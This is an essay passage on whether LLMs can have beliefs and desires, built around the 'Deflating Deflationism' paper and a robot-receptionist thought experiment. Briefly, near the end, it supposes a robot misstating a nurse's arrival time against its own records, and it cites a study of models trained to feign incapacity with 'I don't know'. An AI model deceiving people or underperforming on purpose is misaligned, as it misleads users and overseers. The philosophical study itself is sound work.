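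Still, forgers copy the features that people check and that are easy to reproduce, such as a robot's eyes or a sentence beginning "I want". To fake version B's adjustments reliably, an engineer would have to build a system that kept track of the patient and the nurse, and that system would be very like version B.

### When a system fails a similar task

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two debunking arguments against attributing mental states to LLMs. In its terms, deflationists think every such attribution is mistaken, while inflationists think at least some are right. The paper, written by four philosophers and researchers, two of them at Google, defends a cautious inflationism.

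One argument appeals to failures to generalise. Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor had concluded that she understood arithmetic, but now he suspects that she memorised his questions. Similarly, if an LLM passes one test of an ability but fails another that it should pass if it had the ability, we should be less confident that it does.

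Researchers often use false-belief stories, in which an object moves while a character is away, to test whether LLMs can work out what others believe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning (2026)* tested 41 LLMs and found that they can be sensitive to what characters believe, and that larger models are more sensitive. But it notes a growing number of studies in which small changes to such tasks disrupt performance. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models (2026)* found that results depended strongly on whether the question contained a verb such as "thinks".

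Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such results can be informative but give several reasons for caution. A system may have an ability and still fail to show it. For example, LLMs have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count.

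People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, without noticing that Noah built the Ark. LLMs have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but LLMs have given it even when the story was changed so that the mother died. This mistake doesn't show that LLMs can't reason if the Moses mistake doesn't show that about people.

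Deciding what counts as a new test is also hard. A false-belief story with different names may be too close to the training text, but nobody has said how different it needs to be. Critics also have to decide which human features a mental state requires. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of belief, a machine without it has no beliefs, however well it reasons. Similarly, someone who thinks desire includes disappointment will not change their mind because the receptionist passes another test.

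These replies show that one failure rarely settles the matter, but failures can still count against the attribution. Suppose the nurse arrives in a raincoat and version B keeps asking the patient to wait. It may have failed to recognise her. The patient can say, "That's the nurse, in the raincoat." If the robot then stops, the problem was its perception. If it keeps asking after several such corrections, it becomes less plausible that the robot is failing to recognise the nurse, or that it was trying to keep the patient there only until she came.

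### When the causal history seems to explain everything

The other debunking argument is based on how an LLM came to behave as it does. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In a superfluity argument, the critic says that we can fully explain the behaviour without a mental state, so we needn't suppose there is one. In an exclusion argument, the critic says that the system lacks something the mental state requires, so the state can't explain the behaviour. Either form can be based on how the model was trained or how it works. The table applies their scheme to the receptionist's "I want you to wait".

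| The critic appeals to | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model says "I want" because people often wrote it | The model never learned language by sharing thoughts with a listener, so it can't want to tell anybody anything |
| Mechanism | The words come from multiplying matrices, so a desire would add nothing to the explanation | Multiplying matrices doesn't involve a body, and desire requires one |

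Grzankowski and colleagues say that a superfluity argument must meet two requirements to work. One, which they call Competition, is that accepting the non-mental explanation must mean rejecting the mental one. A neuroscientist might explain why a man in the waiting room walked to the coffee machine by describing what his neurons did. Most of us would still say that he went because he wanted coffee. A critic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out desires in an LLM must either say that neurons rule them out in people too, or explain why the two cases differ. A few philosophers take the first option, arguing that if the neurons are enough to move the man's legs, his desire plays no part in moving them. But this argument would debunk everyone's desires.

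Explanations that appeal to training face a similar problem. "It was trained to predict the next word" describes a huge number of tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to produce the conclusion of an argument. The training objective is compatible with the model recalling that sentence, and also with it having learned to reason because reasoning helps it predict text.

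Their other requirement, Better Explanation, is that the non-mental explanation must be superior. Critics usually say that it is simpler because it assumes less, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicts the next word" would fit whatever the receptionist said, whether it told the patient to stay or to go home, so it doesn't help anyone predict which it will say. Similarly, one can in principle explain everything a person does as matter in motion without learning anything about what that person will do next.

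Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the prediction that LLMs will fail when a test changes slightly to the hypothesis that the models rely on superficial patterns. One might object that the training explanation itself makes this prediction, but training to predict text could produce either a model that relies on such patterns or one with a more general ability.

The receptionist example shows both requirements more clearly. In version A, a camera detects movement and triggers a recording. This explanation competes with the claim that the robot wants the patient to stay, because it implies that the robot will do nothing more if she leaves. It is also the better explanation, because the robot does nothing more when she leaves. So the son's argument succeeds against version A.

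With version B, he has a harder choice. If he says only that its software is doing calculations, his explanation would fit anything the robot did, so he can't use it to predict the robot's behaviour. If he describes the calculations in enough detail to make predictions, he will have to mention a stored task that leads the robot to try one method after another and stays active until the nurse comes. That description is compatible with the claim that the robot has a desire, and on some views it is a description of the desire.

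Exclusion arguments don't depend on competition, but the critic must show that the system lacks some feature and that a mental state requires it. Bender and three colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model writes without representing what its reader is thinking, because it has never learned from exchanging thoughts with anyone. Grzankowski and colleagues find this hard to establish. Developers train many LLMs further on people's ratings of their answers, and a model could plausibly learn something about what people want from that training.

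It may be clear that a system lacks a feature but doubtful that the feature matters. An LLM on a server has no body, for example, but whether desire or consciousness requires one is disputed. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the prospects for exclusion arguments are "bleak", which seems too strong. An enactivist has reasons for thinking that only something that can flourish or suffer has desires, and those reasons don't fail just because other people reject them. But she can't assume her theory and then present what follows from it as a discovery about LLMs.

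### Where the debunking works

Grzankowski and colleagues concede that when an LLM reports having an experience, its training on text full of such reports plausibly gives a complete explanation of how it can do so. They accept that this explanation does compete with the claim that the LLM is conscious. A chatbot's report that it feels lonely is therefore very little reason to think that it does.

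*Who Put the I in AI? (2026)* supports a similar suspicion, that a model may talk about experience by drawing on people's descriptions of themselves, with nothing inside it that corresponds to the words. To find out where such talk comes from, the paper asks a model the same open-ended questions at every stage of its training and directly counts relevant material in the training text. Evidence like this could show when a particular way of speaking appeared, which is more specific than saying that an LLM imitates people.

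The debunking argument seems to work against *reports* of desire too. People write "I want" at least as readily as they write "I feel", so if training explains how an LLM can say "I feel lonely", it also explains how one can say "I want you to wait". A defender of version B has to rely on other evidence, such as the robot's offer to keep the patient's place in the queue and the fact that it tells a nurse if she leaves. With experience, it is much less clear what an LLM could do, apart from reporting it, that would count as evidence.

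Training a model to imitate may also change more than its words. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them (2026)* reports tests on several LLMs. Some of these tests compared a version trained to seem incapable with one trained to seem capable, measuring how likely each was to choose "I don't know" on questions that both had answered correctly when that option was missing. This is a good kind of test because it checks whether training a model to talk in a certain way also changes what it does on another task. If it does, "it was trained to say that" no longer rules out a state behind the words, since the training may have produced one. We would still need a theory of belief to decide whether that state is a belief or only a habit that resembles one.

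### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues criticise both debunking arguments and propose what they call modest inflationism. They think people's readiness to attribute a state to LLMs is some reason to accept the attribution, as long as there is a plausible, undemanding account of that state. They think beliefs, desires and knowledge meet this condition, and cite Fodor's account of belief and desire as an example. They are much more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency, which seem to require a richer and more integrated mind.

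On this view, a robot's intentions may be harder to establish than its desires, if intending something means having weighed the options and settled on one. Deception is also demanding, although it need not involve any feeling. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* points out that a deceiver must mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. If the receptionist tells the patient that the nurse is two minutes away when its own records show twenty, it may be deceiving her. If the records wrongly show two, it has only passed on a mistake.

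Despite the objection that people project, Grzankowski and colleagues give weight to people's attributions, mainly as evidence about what words like "belief" and "desire" mean. They compare these words to "plant". Biologists can correct ordinary usage, for instance by pointing out that kelp is not a plant, but they still rely on it to see that the word fits all green plants better than some narrower group. If people readily say that LLMs have desires, anyone who denies it has to explain why so many of them are wrong.

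Two things weaken this evidence. People don't always mean their attributions literally, as with the angry cartoon duck, and a figure of speech tells us little about what desire is. Grzankowski and colleagues would presumably answer that we should take such statements literally unless somebody offers a better reading. Companies also partly create the usage by building agents that say "I want". If enough of them did so, people might start to use "desire" more loosely, but this would hardly show that the stricter usage had been a mistake.

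The paper also discusses the objection that its view is trivial. It claims only that if an LLM meets the conditions of Fodor's account, or any other undemanding one, we may say that the LLM has desires in that sense. It doesn't claim that any of these accounts is the correct account of human desire. A critic can then complain that the claim about LLMs is true by definition, just as almost anybody is tall if "tall" means over a metre.

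They reply that a good undemanding account of belief is not an arbitrary definition, because it may pick out a simpler state that is real and mental in its own right, even if it leaves out much of what human belief involves. They call a state that meets Fodor's conditions for belief an "F-belief". An LLM with an F-belief would then have a basic kind of belief, without the self-awareness or emotion that may go with ours.

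This answers the critic only if F-beliefs are a basic kind of belief, in the way that an air rifle is arguably a basic kind of gun and a toy gun is not. Grzankowski and colleagues present this claim more as a working hypothesis than as something proven.

They also face a trade-off in choosing an account of desire, because a less demanding account makes it easier to show that a robot has desires in that sense, but makes the conclusion less informative. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a very undemanding account from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Version B seems to meet this condition easily, but a thermostat might too, if we are generous in attributing beliefs to it.

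Freire and colleagues are more sceptical. They accept that describing AI systems *as if* they had goals can be useful, but find no strong evidence that LLMs have genuine intentionality. They think that self-generated goals, motivation and joint activity with other people may all be relevant to it, though they acknowledge that philosophers dispute how. Part of their disagreement with Grzankowski and colleagues is therefore about how strict the criteria for having goals or intentions should be, which more evidence about LLMs would not resolve.

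### How much a piece of evidence is worth

A patient can use probabilities to see which features of the clinic's robot receptionist should change her mind. Suppose she knows that it is either version A or version B, and that version A is more common. Before she meets it, she puts the odds that it is version B at 1 to 4, or one chance in five. The numbers here are invented.

She updates the odds by multiplying them by a ratio: the probability of what she observes if the robot is version B, divided by its probability if the robot is version A. Both versions have eyes and say "I want you to wait", so for these cues the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

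She then obstructs the robot by talking over it, showing it a card that says she is deaf, and walking towards the door. Suppose the probability that it finds new means after these obstacles is 0.8 for version B and 0.05 for version A. The probability for version A is not zero because a nurse might happen to come out at the right moment, making it seem that the robot had called the nurse.

| What she observes | Probability in B | Probability in A | Ratio | New odds of B to A |
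|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has eyes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| It says "I want you to wait" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| It finds new means after repeated obstacles | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 4 to 1 |
| It finds no new means | 0.2 | 0.95 | About 0.21 | 1 to 19 |

The result is easier to see with 100 robots, 20 of version B and 80 of version A. Sixteen of the version B robots find new means, and only 4 of the version A robots seem to. So if she meets a robot that seems to find new means, the odds that it is version B are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1. If it finds none, it is one of the remaining 4 version B or 76 version A robots, and the odds fall to 1 to 19.

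With these numbers, the son is right about the eyes and the words but wrong about the behaviour. The calculation can also include his stronger objection. If engineers gave version A a few extra recordings to play whenever someone ignored the first, it might seem to find new means with probability 0.4. The ratio would then be only 2, and the odds would rise from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2. The patient would learn more from an obstacle the engineers had not foreseen.

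She should also consider possibilities that the calculation leaves out. Suppose a hidden person controls ten more robots, in addition to the original hundred, and these also find new means with probability 0.8. That adds 8 robots to the 20 that pass her test. Of these 28, 16 are version B (about 57 per cent), 4 are version A, and 8 are acting on the operator's desire.

The odds of 4 to 1 concern only how the robot works. Her observations do not settle the philosophical question of whether something that works like version B has a desire. Suppose she is sure that version A has no desires but gives a 50 per cent chance to the view that version B does. She should then be 10 per cent confident that the robot wants her to stay before her test, and 40 per cent confident after it. However many obstacles she invents, she will not get above 50 per cent unless she also changes her mind about what desire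 requires. After the same test, an interpretationist who thought version B's behaviour was enough for desire would already be at 80 per cent, and someone who agreed with Searle would still be close to zero.

### Dismissing a machine because it is a machine

The son could make the opposite mistake. If he says that the receptionist can't want anything because it is only a robot, he has assumed the answer. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Harnad's explanation of the idea behind Alan Turing's test. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that could write the same letters just because it was a machine. A lifetime of letters is far more evidence than a few minutes in a waiting room. Grzankowski and colleagues also allow that further facts can overturn the conclusion, but those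 facts have to be about what the machine can do or how it works.

People often dismiss LLMs in the same way, using the word "just". Hussain, Mata and Wulff call this habit "Justaism" in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They complain that people who say LLMs are just next-word predictors usually don't say which critical ability the models lack or show that the models lack it.

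Weizenbaum understood the appeal of this argument. He wrote that once a programmer explains a program in plain language, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks, "I could have written that". The observer is right to be disappointed with ELIZA, because the explanation shows how little the program was doing. But an explanation can also show that a system does a great deal. The nurse would still want the patient to stay even if a full account of her brain mentioned only cells and chemicals.

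We also shouldn't hold machines to a standard that people fail to meet. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) argued that absolute understanding is impossible for humans as well as machines, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Capraro warns that people who hear LLMs talk like humans may wrongly conclude that humans think like LLMs, though he presents this as a hypothesis and has no data yet on how common the mistake is. Critics who dismiss machines on the grounds that they merely predict and recombine should be careful, because people also do both.

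"It's only a robot" is equally true of versions A and B, so it doesn't help the son's mother tell which one she is talking to. If she takes it to mean that she can slip out unnoticed, she will be right about version A, but with version B a nurse may meet her at the door.
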